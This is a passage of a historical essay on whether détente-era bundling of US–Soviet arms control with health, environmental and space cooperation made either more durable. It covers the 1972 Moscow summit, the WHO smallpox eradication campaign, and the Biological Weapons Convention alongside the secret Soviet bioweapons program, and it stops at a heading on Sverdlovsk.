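# Arms control bundled with health, environmental and space cooperation during détente, and what it suggests for AI diplomacy

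## The question and the Cold War setting

In the last week of May 1972, at a summit meeting in Moscow, the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreements limiting long-range nuclear weapons. During the same week they agreed to work together on pollution, medicine, space flight and science. The pollution agreement came before the nuclear ones. President Richard Nixon and Nikolai Podgorny, the Soviet head of state, signed it on the evening of 23 May together with the health agreement, in a ceremony of twelve minutes, going by the archive caption in History in Pieces' *President Nixon's Trip to the Soviet Union 1972*. Three days later Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev, the Communist Party leader who actually ran the country, signed the ABM Treaty, which limited defenses against ballistic missiles, and the SALT I Interim Agreement, a five-year freeze on long-range missile launchers.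 (SALT stands for Strategic Arms Limitation Talks.)

Nixon argued that the civilian agreements would help keep the peace. On 1 June he told Congress that they would create a "steadily growing vested interest in the maintenance of good relations". The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, quoted the speech at the start of its 1975 review of the cooperative programs. In his memoirs, which the Nixon Foundation (2016) quotes, Nixon similarly described the summit agreements as a first stage, meant to give the Soviet Union a larger stake in stability.

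If he was right, joint work on pollution and heart disease made the nuclear limits more durable. The arms talks could also have given scientists political cover they would otherwise have lacked, or each kind of cooperation could have survived or failed for its own reasons. The answer matters today because the United States and China now hold talks on AI and must decide whether to pair them with work on other catastrophic risks.

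Two terms recur throughout. A technical agreement is an agreement to cooperate in science, health, the environment, space or a similar civilian field. A bundle, or package, is a set of agreements on different subjects that governments negotiate for, and sign at, the same political occasion.

### Why the two governments came to the table

The summit was the high point of détente (French for "relaxation"), the easing of US–Soviet relations from about 1969 to 1979. The historian Siegelbaum, in *Détente*, dates it more narrowly, from the late 1960s to the mid-1970s, but the longer span includes both the opening of the arms talks and the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan that ended détente.

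Nuclear parity was one of three things that brought the governments together. The Soviet Union had trailed the United States in nuclear weapons since the 1940s, but by the end of the 1960s it had roughly caught up, and each country could destroy the other. Soviet leaders wanted the United States to recognize this equality formally, and American leaders could no longer count on a lead.

Another was the war in Vietnam, which had drained the United States of money and confidence. Nixon wanted to get out without appearing beaten, and hoped that the Soviet Union, which supplied North Vietnam, would press its ally to settle.

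The last was China. The two large communist powers had fallen out so badly that they clashed on their border, and Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, saw that better relations with Beijing would give them leverage in Moscow. Kissinger flew to Beijing in secret in July 1971. After Nixon announced that he would go too, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, suddenly showed Kissinger renewed interest in a summit, according to the State Department historians' summary in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1969-1976, Volume I*.

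Technical cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union had its own history, which began before détente. GAO traced it to 1956, when a severe polio outbreak in the Soviet Union led the two countries to exchange teams of medical scientists. A general agreement on exchanges followed in 1958. That same year, at the annual assembly of the World Health Organization (WHO), a Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed a worldwide campaign to eradicate smallpox. Manela's 2010 article *A Pox on Your Narrative* tells that story as part of Cold War history.

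The arms talks started a decade later. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) dates their announcement to July 1968 and their opening to November 1969. NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT II)* records that the second round produced a treaty, SALT II, which never took legal effect. The Office of the Historian's *1969–1976* outlines the political events in between.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
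| 1958 | The two governments sign a general exchanges agreement; the Soviet Union proposes smallpox eradication | GAO; Manela |
| 1965 | President Lyndon Johnson commits the United States to the smallpox campaign | Manela |
| 1967 | The WHO begins a properly funded campaign | Manela |
| November 1969 | The strategic arms talks open | NTI |
| February 1972 | Nixon visits Beijing | Office of the Historian |
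| May 1972 | Nixon visits Moscow | Office of the Historian |
| January 1973 | US involvement in the Vietnam War ends | Office of the Historian |
| November 1974 | The two sides agree on a framework for SALT II at Vladivostok | Office of the Historian |
| August 1975 | The Helsinki Accords recognize Europe's postwar borders | Siegelbaum |
| 1977 | The smallpox campaign reaches its goal | Manela |
| June 1979 | The two leaders sign SALT II | NTI |
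| December 1979 | Soviet forces enter Afghanistan; a US-led boycott of the Moscow Olympics follows in 1980 | Siegelbaum |
| 1991 | A new treaty, START I, supersedes SALT II; the Soviet Union dissolves | NTI |

### Linkage and insulation

Nixon and Kissinger believed that progress on one issue should depend on the other side's conduct on another, and they called this linkage. Documents collected by the Office of the Historian show them using the word in two senses that are easily confused. The first was a threat to withhold cooperation. Soon after his inauguration, Nixon wrote to his defense secretary, Melvin Laird, that the Soviets must not expect the benefits of cooperation in one area while exploiting tension in another. Kissinger described the second, more optimistic sense to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, saying that progress on one subject would add momentum to progress on the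 rest.

If linkage means building momentum, a successful cancer project should make arms control a little easier. But if it means threatening to withdraw cooperation, bundling could shorten the project's life, because the project could be cancelled when the Soviet Union misbehaves.

In practice the policy was looser than either version. The Office of the Historian's *11. Editorial Note* records that Nixon told Dobrynin in February 1969 that agreement on one issue need not wait for the settlement of others. Yet Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Decade of Détente* quotes Kissinger as later saying that the administration had made progress on Vietnam "something of a condition" for movement on trade, the Middle East or arms limits. Less than two months before the summit, North Vietnam launched an offensive, largely with Soviet supplies, and Nixon and Kissinger decided to threaten to cancel the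 meeting unless Moscow reined in its ally. The summit took place, and the war went on for the rest of the year. Linkage seems to have given way because both sides wanted the agreements too much.

The opposite policy, insulation, is to keep one area of cooperation going whatever happens in others. It is older than the Cold War. Manela shows that by the 1930s health officials took it for granted that governments could fight epidemics together while quarreling about everything else, and quotes one who wrote in 1935 that such cooperation "placidly continues, however hostile or competitive other relationships may become".

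A government can't fully protect cooperation and also use it as leverage, because leverage depends on the possibility of cutting the cooperation off. Nixon's "vested interest" can be read two ways. On one reading, Soviet leaders would behave better for fear of losing the projects, which requires the threat. But Nixon also spoke of forming habits and strengthening ties between institutions. These could work without any threat, by creating scientists and officials on both sides who would argue for good relations, but that would take time and projects that somebody values enough to defend.

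### Treaties and executive agreements

The documents of May 1972 took different legal forms. In US law, a treaty is an international agreement that the president may ratify only after two-thirds of the Senate has consented (Mulligan, 2023, *International Law and Agreements*). An executive agreement also binds the country under international law, but the president makes it without that Senate procedure. An executive agreement that both houses of Congress approve through ordinary legislation is called a congressional-executive agreement.

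In its letter of 10 June 1972, the State Department (1972) recommended sending the ABM Treaty to the Senate and the Interim Agreement to both houses for a joint resolution. The Interim Agreement's freeze could take effect only if the treaty did. The Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2 on 3 August (Lang 2017, *SMDC History*), and the House passed the resolution on the Interim Agreement by 330 to 7 two weeks later (Voteview, *92nd Congress > House > Vote 566*).

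In that resolution, the U.S. Congress (1972) approved a freeze on launchers and endorsed parts of a declaration of principles from the summit. In one of those parts, the two governments had agreed that "efforts to obtain unilateral advantage at the expense of the other" were inconsistent with peaceful relations. Congress therefore placed the missile limits beside a general standard for Soviet conduct from the beginning, which made it easy to judge the limits by that conduct.

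The technical agreements needed no vote of this kind. GAO classed the four from the summit as executive agreements. The environmental agreement, reproduced in EPA's *U.S. and U.S.S.R. Sign Environmental Cooperation Treaty* (1972), took effect on signature, despite the word "treaty" in the page's title. It ran for five years and renewed automatically for successive five-year terms unless one government gave notice at least six months before a term ended. The Interim Agreement also lasted five years but had no automatic renewal, so its limits would expire unless the two governments replaced them or chose to keep observing them.

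An agreement that renews automatically can stay in force because no government bothered to end it, so its survival is rather weak evidence of commitment. If such an agreement lapses, however, some government has chosen to end it.

### Four tests of whether cooperation lasted

People who say that détente "sustained" cooperation, or failed to, can mean different things, so it helps to ask four separate questions about each agreement.

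1. **Legal force.** Did the agreement remain binding? Dates of entry into force, renewal and expiry settle this.
2. **Activity.** Did people go on doing the work? The environmental agreement set up a joint committee, a body of officials from both countries that approved projects and was normally to meet once a year, so a year without a meeting is a visible sign of trouble.
3. **Useful results.** Did the work produce knowledge, technology or protection that at least one side would not otherwise have had?
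4. **Effect on the other track.** Did technical cooperation change what happened in arms control, or arms control change what happened in technical cooperation?

An agreement can be in force and keep officials busy while producing little benefit. GAO found that the science and technology agreement had led to nine project meetings by December 1973, at least five of which concerned just two projects. The exchange of information under the science and environmental programs had so far been limited and, in GAO's words, "of little technical benefit to the United States". The programs were only about eighteen months old, and GAO thought it was too early to predict their benefits.

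In the same review, GAO wrote that the United States might have to commit more people and funds even though the exchange of know-how might favor the Soviet Union, and that political considerations might justify the concession. Part of the case for paying therefore rested on the fourth test. Counts of meetings or publications are weaker evidence for this test than for the others. Passing it would require showing that some decision about arms would have gone differently without the technical work, or that the technical work would have gone differently without the arms decision. The effect could also be harmful, since a program that seemed to hand technology to a rival could give opponents of détente an argument against the whole policy, including arms limits.

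### The problem of a common cause

If arms control and cooperation on health, the environment and space both flourished in the early 1970s and withered after 1979, that pattern alone would not show that they supported each other. The general state of US–Soviet relations could explain both. Nuclear parity, the Vietnam War and relations with China made the two governments want agreements of many kinds at once, and Nixon told his staff after the summit that "fundamental shifts in the world balance of power" had produced it.

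The end of the period has the same difficulty. The historian Pulcini, in *The 1972 Moscow Summit*, argues that the US government's idea of détente as indivisible "interlocked" the fate of arms control with that of the wider relationship, so that arms control lost momentum when tensions returned. If technical projects shrank at the same time, the cause may have been those same tensions rather than the bundling. Pulcini's argument also allows that bundling may have done harm, since a government that presents everything as a single policy can make a quarrel over one part spread to the others.

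Three kinds of evidence help to separate these possibilities. If arms control faltered while technical work went on unchanged, or the reverse, the general climate can't be the whole explanation. Timing also helps, since a cause has to come before its effect. The strongest evidence would be records in which officials say that they kept or dropped one agreement because of another. The ABM Treaty is a useful case for the first kind of evidence. It remained in force until the United States withdrew in June 2002, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fifty Years Ago, the First Strategic Arms Limitation Agreements Were Concluded* (2022). It therefore outlasted both détente and the Soviet Union.

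### Why smallpox is a useful comparison

The smallpox campaign is a useful comparison because it was a case of US–Soviet cooperation largely outside the package. It began fourteen years before the summit and ran through the WHO. American support came in 1965, when the war in Vietnam was escalating and relations with Moscow were far from détente. Manela attributes the decision partly to the war, which was damaging the American image in poorer countries and gave Johnson a reason to look for a generous project. On this account, competition for influence helped produce the cooperation, which is hard to reconcile with the view that joint technical work simply follows the state of political relations.

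The comparison is not clear-cut. *Smallpox Eradication*, a case study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and the Brookings Institution, found that health experts were mostly "left alone" to do their work, so in practice they were insulated. Yet it also lists the desire for practical applications of détente as one of the campaign's drivers. Part of the disagreement is over the meaning of "détente", which CSIS dates from the Soviet opening to the West in the mid-1950s. But the campaign's busiest decade, from 1967 to 1977, also overlaps with détente in the narrower sense.

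The smallpox campaign differed from the summit projects in other ways that could explain its success. Dozens of countries took part, the two rivals worked through an international organization, and both stood to save money at home once the disease was gone. The campaign shows that the two governments could start a large joint effort without a summit package, but it reached its goal two years before Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, so it did not face the breakdown in relations that the 1972 agreements did.

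## Smallpox eradication through the World Health Organization, 1958–1980

Smallpox killed about a third of the people who caught its most common form. Compulsory vaccination had stopped it from spreading within the Soviet Union by 1936, but travelers kept bringing it back across the southern border. So when the Soviet delegate Viktor Zhdanov addressed the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, in Minneapolis in May 1958, he argued for eradication largely on grounds of cost. Countries that had eliminated smallpox had to keep vaccinating as long as it survived anywhere, and he reasoned that eradicating it worldwide would be cheaper. He thought ten years would be enough, and his government offered 25 million doses of freeze-dried vaccine, which withstands tropical heat.

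*Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966* (Fenner, Henderson, Arita and colleagues, 1988), a chapter of the WHO's official history, traces the idea to Zhdanov himself. It reports 537 Soviet cases between 1950 and 1957, fewer than 70 a year, while Manela and CSIS both write of hundreds a year. If the lower figure is right, protecting the Soviet population was probably only part of the motive. The Soviet Union had just come back to the WHO after staying away for most of a decade and wanted to make a mark there.

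### American coolness and the malaria campaign

The United States was unenthusiastic. It was already paying for much of a WHO campaign to eradicate malaria, begun in 1955, in which the Soviet Union had no role. Manela reads the smallpox proposal as a Soviet attempt to seize the initiative in international health. The American delegation said nothing when the assembly discussed smallpox again in 1959. In a briefing paper that September, before a visit by Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev, US officials suggested inviting the Soviet Union to support the malaria work.

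The assembly still adopted the smallpox program unanimously, but gave it almost no money. The WHO's director-general estimated that vaccinating everyone in the infected areas would cost $97.7 million, while planned spending for 1960 was about $191,000. For several years the WHO's only full-time smallpox staff were one doctor and a secretary, while its malaria division had 28 professionals. Soviet delegates grew more irritated. In 1965 one of them, M. A. Akhmeteli, told the assembly that malaria had been the WHO's "favourite daughter" and smallpox more of a "foster child".

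Yet the Soviet Union and the United States were already supporting the same vaccination campaign in India. Fenner and colleagues record that by 1963 the Indian government was running mass vaccination with about 100 million doses a year from the Soviet Union and substantial American aid in Indian currency, with each donor dealing directly with India.

### Johnson's decision and the budget vote of 1966

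By the early 1960s the malaria campaign was failing, partly because mosquitoes had become resistant to the insecticide DDT. Smallpox looked easier to eradicate because it had no insect carrier or animal host, and almost everyone who caught it developed a rash that a villager could recognize. By 1962, American health officials were saying this to each other.

The United Nations had named 1965 International Cooperation Year. With the Vietnam War hurting the American image, President Johnson wanted to mark the year with a generous gesture. Two Public Health Service officials, Benjamin Blood and James Watt, proposed a presidential promise on smallpox. On 18 May the White House announced that the United States was ready to help make the disease "a thing of the past by 1975".

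The announcement guaranteed no resources. Those came through a measles vaccination program that the US aid agency was supporting in West Africa. In 1965 the agency asked the Communicable Disease Center (CDC) in Atlanta for technical help. Donald Henderson, an epidemiologist there, thought the measles work made little sense because the countries could not afford to continue it once American aid stopped, whereas eradicating smallpox would at least be permanent. The CDC proposed a much larger regional campaign against both diseases. The White House backed the proposal and in November announced plans for 18 countries, later increased to 20.

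Fenner and colleagues conclude that the American commitment was a reluctantly accepted by-product of the measles campaign. Manela gives more weight to foreign policy and shows that officials justified the program differently to different audiences. Johnson spoke of moving beyond the Cold War, while at home one administration official argued that disease and poverty were the best breeding place for communism. The two accounts are compatible, because the CDC's plans grew out of the measles campaign and the White House agreed to them because it was looking for a generous gesture.

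A year later the World Health Assembly considered whether to finance a serious program from the WHO's regular budget. The director-general, Marcolino Candau, doubted that eradication was possible and feared a second public failure after malaria. He asked for $2.4 million, and Manela suspects he expected the Assembly to refuse. France, with Soviet support, proposed a budget ceiling that would have left about $1 million for smallpox. The United States proposed $1.4 million. Both proposals failed, and the full budget then passed with 60 votes, two more than it needed.

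When the WHO voted to give its smallpox eradication program a substantial budget, most of the speakers in favor came from developing countries. Both superpowers had asked for less than the program got, which complicates the usual picture of eradication as a superpower project.

### The campaign, 1967–1980

When the intensified program began in January 1967, smallpox was still spreading in 31 countries and territories with just over a billion inhabitants, and was killing an estimated two million people a year. Henderson moved to Geneva to run the program, while the US government kept paying his salary. His headquarters unit had about ten people, including secretaries. According to *The Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1967-1980*, the next chapter of the official history, the WHO never had more than about 150 professionals working on smallpox in any year, though they guided as many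 as 150,000 workers at times.

The strategy combined mass vaccination with surveillance. Mass vaccination aimed to reach at least 80 percent of the population in every area. Surveillance meant finding cases, working out how each patient had caught the disease, and vaccinating the people nearby. Surveillance worked because smallpox spread slowly. Only patients with a rash passed it on, usually to people in close contact with them, and the next round of cases took 10 to 14 days to appear, so a team that arrived promptly could get ahead of an outbreak. From 1968 vaccinators also had a cheap forked needle that let them vaccinate four or five times as many people with the same amount of vaccine.

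West and central Africa were free of smallpox by 1970. India and Bangladesh proved much harder and needed an intensified effort from late 1973. By early 1976 the only known cases were in Ethiopia, but the disease then spread back into neighboring Somalia, where the last natural case occurred in 1977. An infection from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, followed in 1978. The certificate of eradication, reproduced as the frontispiece of Fenner and colleagues' *Smallpox and its Eradication* (1988), is dated 9 December 1979. According to the same book, the World Health Assembly declared the world free of smallpox in May 1980 and recommended ending routine vaccination.

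### Who paid and who supplied the vaccine

International spending on the program from 1967 to 1979 was about $98 million. The financial tables in *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980* divide it into $33.6 million from the WHO's regular budget, $37.6 million from a voluntary fund that the WHO managed, $24.3 million in direct aid between governments, and $2.5 million from other UN bodies. The total excludes the infected countries' own spending.

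CSIS gives a total of $64 million, including $28 million from 40 countries other than the two superpowers. This total is lower than the $98 million because it covers only donations. Fenner and colleagues list $64.6 million in cash and goods from governments and private donors, including $28.4 million from 40 governments other than the superpowers. The difference between $64 million and $98 million is therefore mostly the WHO's regular budget, which member states financed through compulsory dues.

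The CSIS figure of $32 million for American spending is harder to explain. The same table lists $25.0 million in American gifts. CSIS may be counting some spending from before 1967, or part of the American dues to the WHO. In 1967 the United States paid about 32 percent of the WHO's budget and the Soviet Union about 14 percent. If these shares had held throughout, they would have added roughly $11 million to the American contribution and $5 million to the Soviet one.

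The two countries' relative contributions depend heavily on whether one counts money or vaccine doses. In the table below, the figures for money and for vaccine given directly come from Fenner and colleagues, and those for doses given through the WHO come from Manela.

| Contribution | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts of cash and goods, 1967–1979 | $25.0 million | $8.8 million |
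| Part of those gifts that went directly to countries | $17.4 million | $5.3 million |
| Vaccine given directly to countries, 1958–1979 | 190 million doses | 1.4 billion doses |
| Vaccine given through the WHO, 1967–1984 | 2.4 million doses | 298 million of 465 million doses |

In dollars, the Soviet Union ranks below Sweden, which gave $15.7 million, but the accounts undervalue donated vaccine. Donors set their own prices, which averaged $17 per thousand doses, while production in industrialized countries cost $30 to $40 per thousand in the early 1970s. At that cost, the 1.7 billion Soviet doses would have been worth $51 million to $68 million. This estimate is rough, since many of the doses predate 1967 and Soviet costs may have differed, but it suggests that the Soviet contribution was at least comparable with the American one.

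The Soviet share of the vaccine is also easy to overstate. Manela compares the 1.7 billion Soviet doses with roughly two billion used in the whole campaign. Donations alone add up to about two billion, so the comparison seems to leave out vaccine that the infected countries made themselves. By 1971 laboratories in the affected regions were producing about 250 million doses a year, and India was relying less and less on Soviet supplies. Soviet vaccine mattered most in the early years, when little other good-quality vaccine was available.

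The United States also supplied people and equipment. By the end of 1966, the CDC had recruited and trained a staff of 50 for West and Central Africa. According to CSIS, more than 100 American technical staff worked on the program over its lifetime. From 1974, the US Public Health Service paid nearly $2 million to lease helicopters for Ethiopia.

### How the two sides worked together

For much of the time, the United States and the Soviet Union worked in parallel. The United States took on West and central Africa, and the Soviet Union sent vaccine mainly to India, Afghanistan, Burma and other Asian countries. Most of the work they had to do jointly went through Henderson's office in Geneva.

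The Soviet government at first objected to Henderson's appointment, reasonably arguing that a Russian should run a program it had proposed. Henderson needed Soviet vaccine more than anything else, and at the assembly of May 1967 he rather nervously asked the head of the Soviet delegation, Dmitry Venediktov, for it. By Henderson's account, which Manela quotes, Venediktov replied that "we have checked you out", that they had found him honest, and that he would have their full support. Venediktov could promise vaccine for only one year at a time, but he pointed out that in a planned economy, factories given an annual quota would most likely keep meeting it.

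Some of the Soviet vaccine turned out to be ineffective. Henderson raised the problem privately with his Soviet counterparts and worked with them on quality controls. In October 1968 he told a WHO colleague that such problems would yield to "time and persistence" and should "not be openly discussed". He could also appeal to a clause that Milton Siegel, a WHO official, had inserted in 1958, which required donated vaccine to be of acceptable quality. After 1967 Henderson's staff applied it to every vaccine in WHO-supported programs, including vaccine that one government gave directly to another. A 1967 survey had also found substandard vaccine from many developing countries and some industrialized ones, and the conversation was probably easier because the Soviet Union was not the only country with the problem. The discretion may have had a drawback, since the countries using the vaccine had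 an interest in knowing which batches were weak. Neither Manela nor CSIS explains what those countries were told.

Health workers around the world sent samples from suspected smallpox cases to Geneva. Once a week the office there repacked them and flew them to a reference laboratory, alternating between the CDC in Atlanta and the Research Institute for Viral Preparations in Moscow. The results came back by telex or telephone. According to Fenner and colleagues, the shipments alternated to avoid overburdening either laboratory. This also meant that the evidence for eradication did not rest on one rival's laboratory alone.

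Henderson publicly credited the Soviet Union with starting the program. Before each year's assembly he briefed both delegations, and he relied on them to keep smallpox on the agenda. When health officials in an infected country were uncooperative, he sometimes asked American and Soviet diplomats there to press those officials to cooperate.

Much of this story comes from Henderson, who later called eradication a Cold War victory. He could recall only one intrusion by Cold War politics. Staff hunting for the last cases had adopted a slogan from a novel by the Soviet dissident Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, and Ivan Ladnyi, a Soviet co-author of the official history, insisted on leaving it out of the program's final report. Manela warns that Henderson probably made the cooperation sound too smooth and that the documents show a "more fraught and fragile" relationship, but he gives few examples of the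 friction, so it is hard to judge how serious it was. Henderson also said that he took the Geneva job under duress, but Manela cites other evidence, including an interview with the CDC's former director, suggesting that Henderson maneuvered to get it.

The official history, WHO (1988), needs similar care. Its five authors included Henderson and Ladnyi, who had advised the program in Africa and was an assistant director-general of the WHO from 1976 to 1983, according to the book's biographical notes. Its tables of money and doses are probably more reliable than its judgments of how well everyone got along.

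### Two explanations

Manela argues that the two countries cooperated mainly because their leaders had little to do with the program. Once the Kremlin and the White House had approved it, they showed no sustained interest, partly because they could not easily use it to put pressure on poorer countries. Progress then depended on mid-level experts like Henderson and Venediktov, who shared a faith in modern medicine and had the freedom to act on it. The CDC's director, David Sencer, could move staff and money into Bangladesh with few questions asked. The WHO was a neutral place to work and could take credit that neither superpower would have conceded to the other.

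CSIS agrees about the experts and the WHO but gives more weight to national interest. The United States was spending $15 million to $20 million a year to keep smallpox out, using a vaccine that occasionally caused severe reactions, so eradication would soon pay for itself. Soviet leaders wanted to end imported cases and demonstrate their success in public health.

National interest can't explain the timing, however. The United States stood to save about as much money in 1958, when Zhdanov made this argument, yet it did almost nothing for seven years, until the malaria campaign had faltered and the Vietnam War had escalated. Rivalry explains the timing better. It led the Soviet Union to make the proposal and the United States to hold back, and later it gave the United States a reason to join. Both governments wanted influence in Asia and Africa, and smallpox was a cheap and uncontroversial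 way to seek it. Competition could produce cooperation because the two sides had different things to give, and neither lost anything when the other gave more.

Senior WHO officials were often an obstacle. In 1966 they told the regional offices to be ready to spend smallpox money on general health services, and they tried to cut the headquarters budget until Henderson threatened to turn down the job. The WHO could not compel any country to take part. Most of the superpowers' help also bypassed its accounts, with about 70 percent of the American gifts and more than 80 percent of the Soviet vaccine going directly to countries. But the WHO provided a common plan, quality standards for vaccine, and an office that both sides were willing to deal with. It also brought in other governments, whose money was crucial near the end.

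The lack of interest from above left the experts free but short of money. In February 1976, when known smallpox was confined to a single country, Henderson wrote that he could not fund the work in Ethiopia beyond April or May. Fenner and colleagues found that staff had to make personal and often repeated appeals for every contribution.

### Whether détente made a difference

The main decisions came too early for détente to have caused them. The Soviet Union proposed eradication in 1958, the United States joined in 1965, and the intensified program started in 1967, almost three years before the arms talks opened.

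The events of 1968 are a better test of whether the general state of relations explains both the arms talks and the smallpox work, and in this case it does not. In August Soviet forces invaded Czechoslovakia, and Johnson postponed the arms talks that the two governments had been about to begin. The talks did not start until November 1969. The smallpox work continued, and two months after the invasion Henderson described relations with the Soviets as "most satisfactory", in the same memorandum in which he advised silence about the vaccine.

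The Moscow summit did not bring the program more money either. The health agreement that Nixon signed there was a separate arrangement between the American and Soviet governments. International spending on the program fell from $7.5 million in 1969 to $5.9 million in 1972 and $5.0 million in 1973, the lowest figure of the period, because the United States had finished its work in West and central Africa and India was making more of its own vaccine. When spending recovered, reaching $13.3 million in 1975, Sweden provided much of the increase, with help from Norway and Denmark.

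Détente may still have helped in ways that don't appear in a budget, for example by making it easier for Soviet and American diplomats to press the same health minister. But Manela, who worked from the archives of the WHO and the US government, describes no decision about smallpox that depended on an arms agreement. It seems even less likely that the smallpox program helped arms control. Soviet scientists were secretly developing smallpox as a weapon while their colleagues helped to eradicate it, so the cooperation did not restrain even the military program closest to it. And leaders on both sides paid so little attention to eradication that it could hardly have given them much reason to limit their missiles.

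## The 1972 ban on biological weapons and the secret Soviet program, 1972–1992

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in Washington, London and Moscow on 10 April 1972, six weeks before the Moscow summit, and entered into force on 26 March 1975. The Soviet Union gave most of the vaccine donated to the smallpox campaign in the same years that it negotiated, signed and broke this treaty. Its conduct is therefore a good test of whether fighting disease together makes governments less willing to use disease as a weapon.

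The new convention banned possessing biological weapons, whereas the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned only their use. Its text, published by the U.S. Department of State, forbids governments to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. It also forbids weapons and equipment designed to deliver them. Governments had nine months from entry into force to destroy whatever they held, and the ban has no end date.

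The convention itself bundled the weapons ban with some scientific and health cooperation. In Article X, the parties promised "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful biology, and those able to do so promised to work together to prevent disease. The convention set up no organization to carry out the ban or the exchange.

### Why the treaty had no inspections

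Britain proposed a separate ban on biological weapons in July 1969. In November Nixon renounced them unilaterally and restricted American work to defense. The Soviet Union insisted on a treaty that also covered chemical weapons, but dropped that demand in March 1971. American and Soviet negotiators then worked out a common draft and submitted it on 5 August 1971.

Their draft left out two parts of the British draft, a ban on research and provisions for on-site verification, according to Leitenberg's testimony to the US Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). Soviet resistance was the main reason for dropping verification. *Biological Weapons Arms Control* (2019) notes that Moscow would not consider inspections on its territory before 1986, and American officials did not expect it to. Cross (2021) cites the American negotiator, James Leonard, who called the result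 a "gentleman's agreement". But the United States also resisted constraints that might have limited its defensive research, according to Pandora Report's *Forging the Biological Weapon Convention* (2025).

Satellites could count missile launchers, which made nuclear limits easier to check, but they could not show what a laboratory was for. A government that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. France abstained when the General Assembly endorsed the convention, partly because it considered the controls inadequate. The risk probably seemed small to the United States, which had already given up its own biological weapons and would lose little if the treaty failed.

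### The decision to expand the program

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928. Leitenberg writes that the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the program at the end of 1971. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, places the decision between 1969 and 1971. Both agree that the Soviet government had decided to break the treaty before signing it. They also wrote the fullest history of the program, published in 2012.

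Zilinskas traces the expansion to two people, Yuri Ovchinnikov and Yefim Smirnov. Ovchinnikov, a chemist at the Academy of Sciences, advised the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. He wanted money to help Soviet biology catch up, which had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed genetics. According to a quotation that Zilinskas allows may be apocryphal, he said that the party would not pay for ten medicines, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". His ally Smirnov, the general in charge of the existing program, had to answer colleagues who thought biological weapons were useless now that the country had so many nuclear ones.

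Much of this account is reconstructed, because the official documents on the decision are still classified. Zilinskas relied heavily on interviews with scientists from the program's nominally civilian branch, who were not senior enough to know how the leadership decided.

Détente may have made the expansion easier to approve. At a Politburo meeting in 1971, facing critics of the new policy, Brezhnev reportedly said, "We communists have to string along with the capitalists for a while." He promised that large military programs would continue in the meantime. Zilinskas suggests that Brezhnev may have welcomed the biological program as proof that he was keeping this promise. If so, the political bargain that allowed him to sign agreements with Nixon also contributed to the violation of one of them.

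American deception is another possible cause. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed false information about chemical and biological weapons to Soviet intelligence, and after Nixon's renunciation a double agent reported that the American program was secretly continuing. The deception lasted until mid-1971. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas suggested in their book that such stories may have led the Soviet Union to expand at least one part of its program. Two years later Leitenberg testified that, judging by interviews with Soviet officials and scientists, the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. The two statements do not quite contradict each other, because the testimony is about the decision itself and the book's suggestion is about only part of what followed.

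The United States also tried openness by letting the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, and three colleagues visit former weapons facilities in August 1972, three months after the summit. The facilities were becoming cancer laboratories. Petrovsky complained that the visit was superficial. Afterwards the KGB, the Soviet security service, kept telling scientists in the Soviet weapons program that the American program continued and that they had to keep up with it, though senior intelligence officers probably knew this was untrue.

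### An unreported outbreak at Aralsk

In the summer of 1971 smallpox broke out in Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea in Soviet Kazakhstan. The Soviet Union had not had a case for over ten years. Ten people caught the disease and three died. Local officials quarantined the city and vaccinated more than 50,000 people, which contained the outbreak. The outside world learned of the outbreak only when Tucker (2002) announced the translation of an official Soviet report on it.

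The first patient had been on a research ship that crossed the sea in July. Public health investigators guessed that she had caught the disease at a port of call, from a case brought in from Afghanistan. They did not know that the Ministry of Defense had its main testing ground for biological weapons on an island in the same sea. Alan Zelicoff, an American scientist, later concluded that a weapons test had infected her on about 30 July, which would have been six days before the Soviet Union submitted the agreed text of the ban.

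Rigdon and Fricker, in *Smallpox*, call the evidence for this circumstantial. But RFE/RL reports that Petr Burgasov, a retired Soviet general who had been a leading figure in the weapons program, told a Moscow newspaper that a smallpox test had caused deaths in Aralsk, though he gave no year. A weapons test therefore seems the likelier explanation, but nobody has produced a record of it.

### Zhdanov's later career

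By the 1980s the program had 40 to 50 facilities, spread across the ministries of defense, agriculture and health and a new organization called Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian enterprise. The Strategic Studies Quarterly review *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* puts the staff at 65,000. An interagency council on molecular biology and genetics coordinated the science. The encyclopedia article *Yuri Ovchinnikov (biochemist)* calls this council the program's "nerve centre".

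Viktor Zhdanov chaired this council. He had proposed smallpox eradication in 1958, then left the health ministry in 1961 and returned to research on viruses. In the West he was still seen as a friend of international cooperation, and he ran joint projects on influenza and hepatitis with American government laboratories. In her chapter *Return to Obolensk*, the writer Wendy Orent describes her unease at finding the name Zhdanov among the program's designers. An American publication had given the first name as Vladimir, so it might have been someone else. Orent then turned to a privately published memoir by Igor Domaradskij, the council's former deputy director.

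Because Zhdanov chaired the council, it is hard to believe that he did not know its purpose. His influence over it is less clear, since Zilinskas gives the leading roles to Ovchinnikov and Smirnov. The 1958 proposal may still have been sincere, since it came more than a decade before the expansion and the Soviet Union had good public health reasons for it. But his career shows that the health experts and the weapons experts were not always different people.

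### Sverdlovsk and the limits of scientific contact

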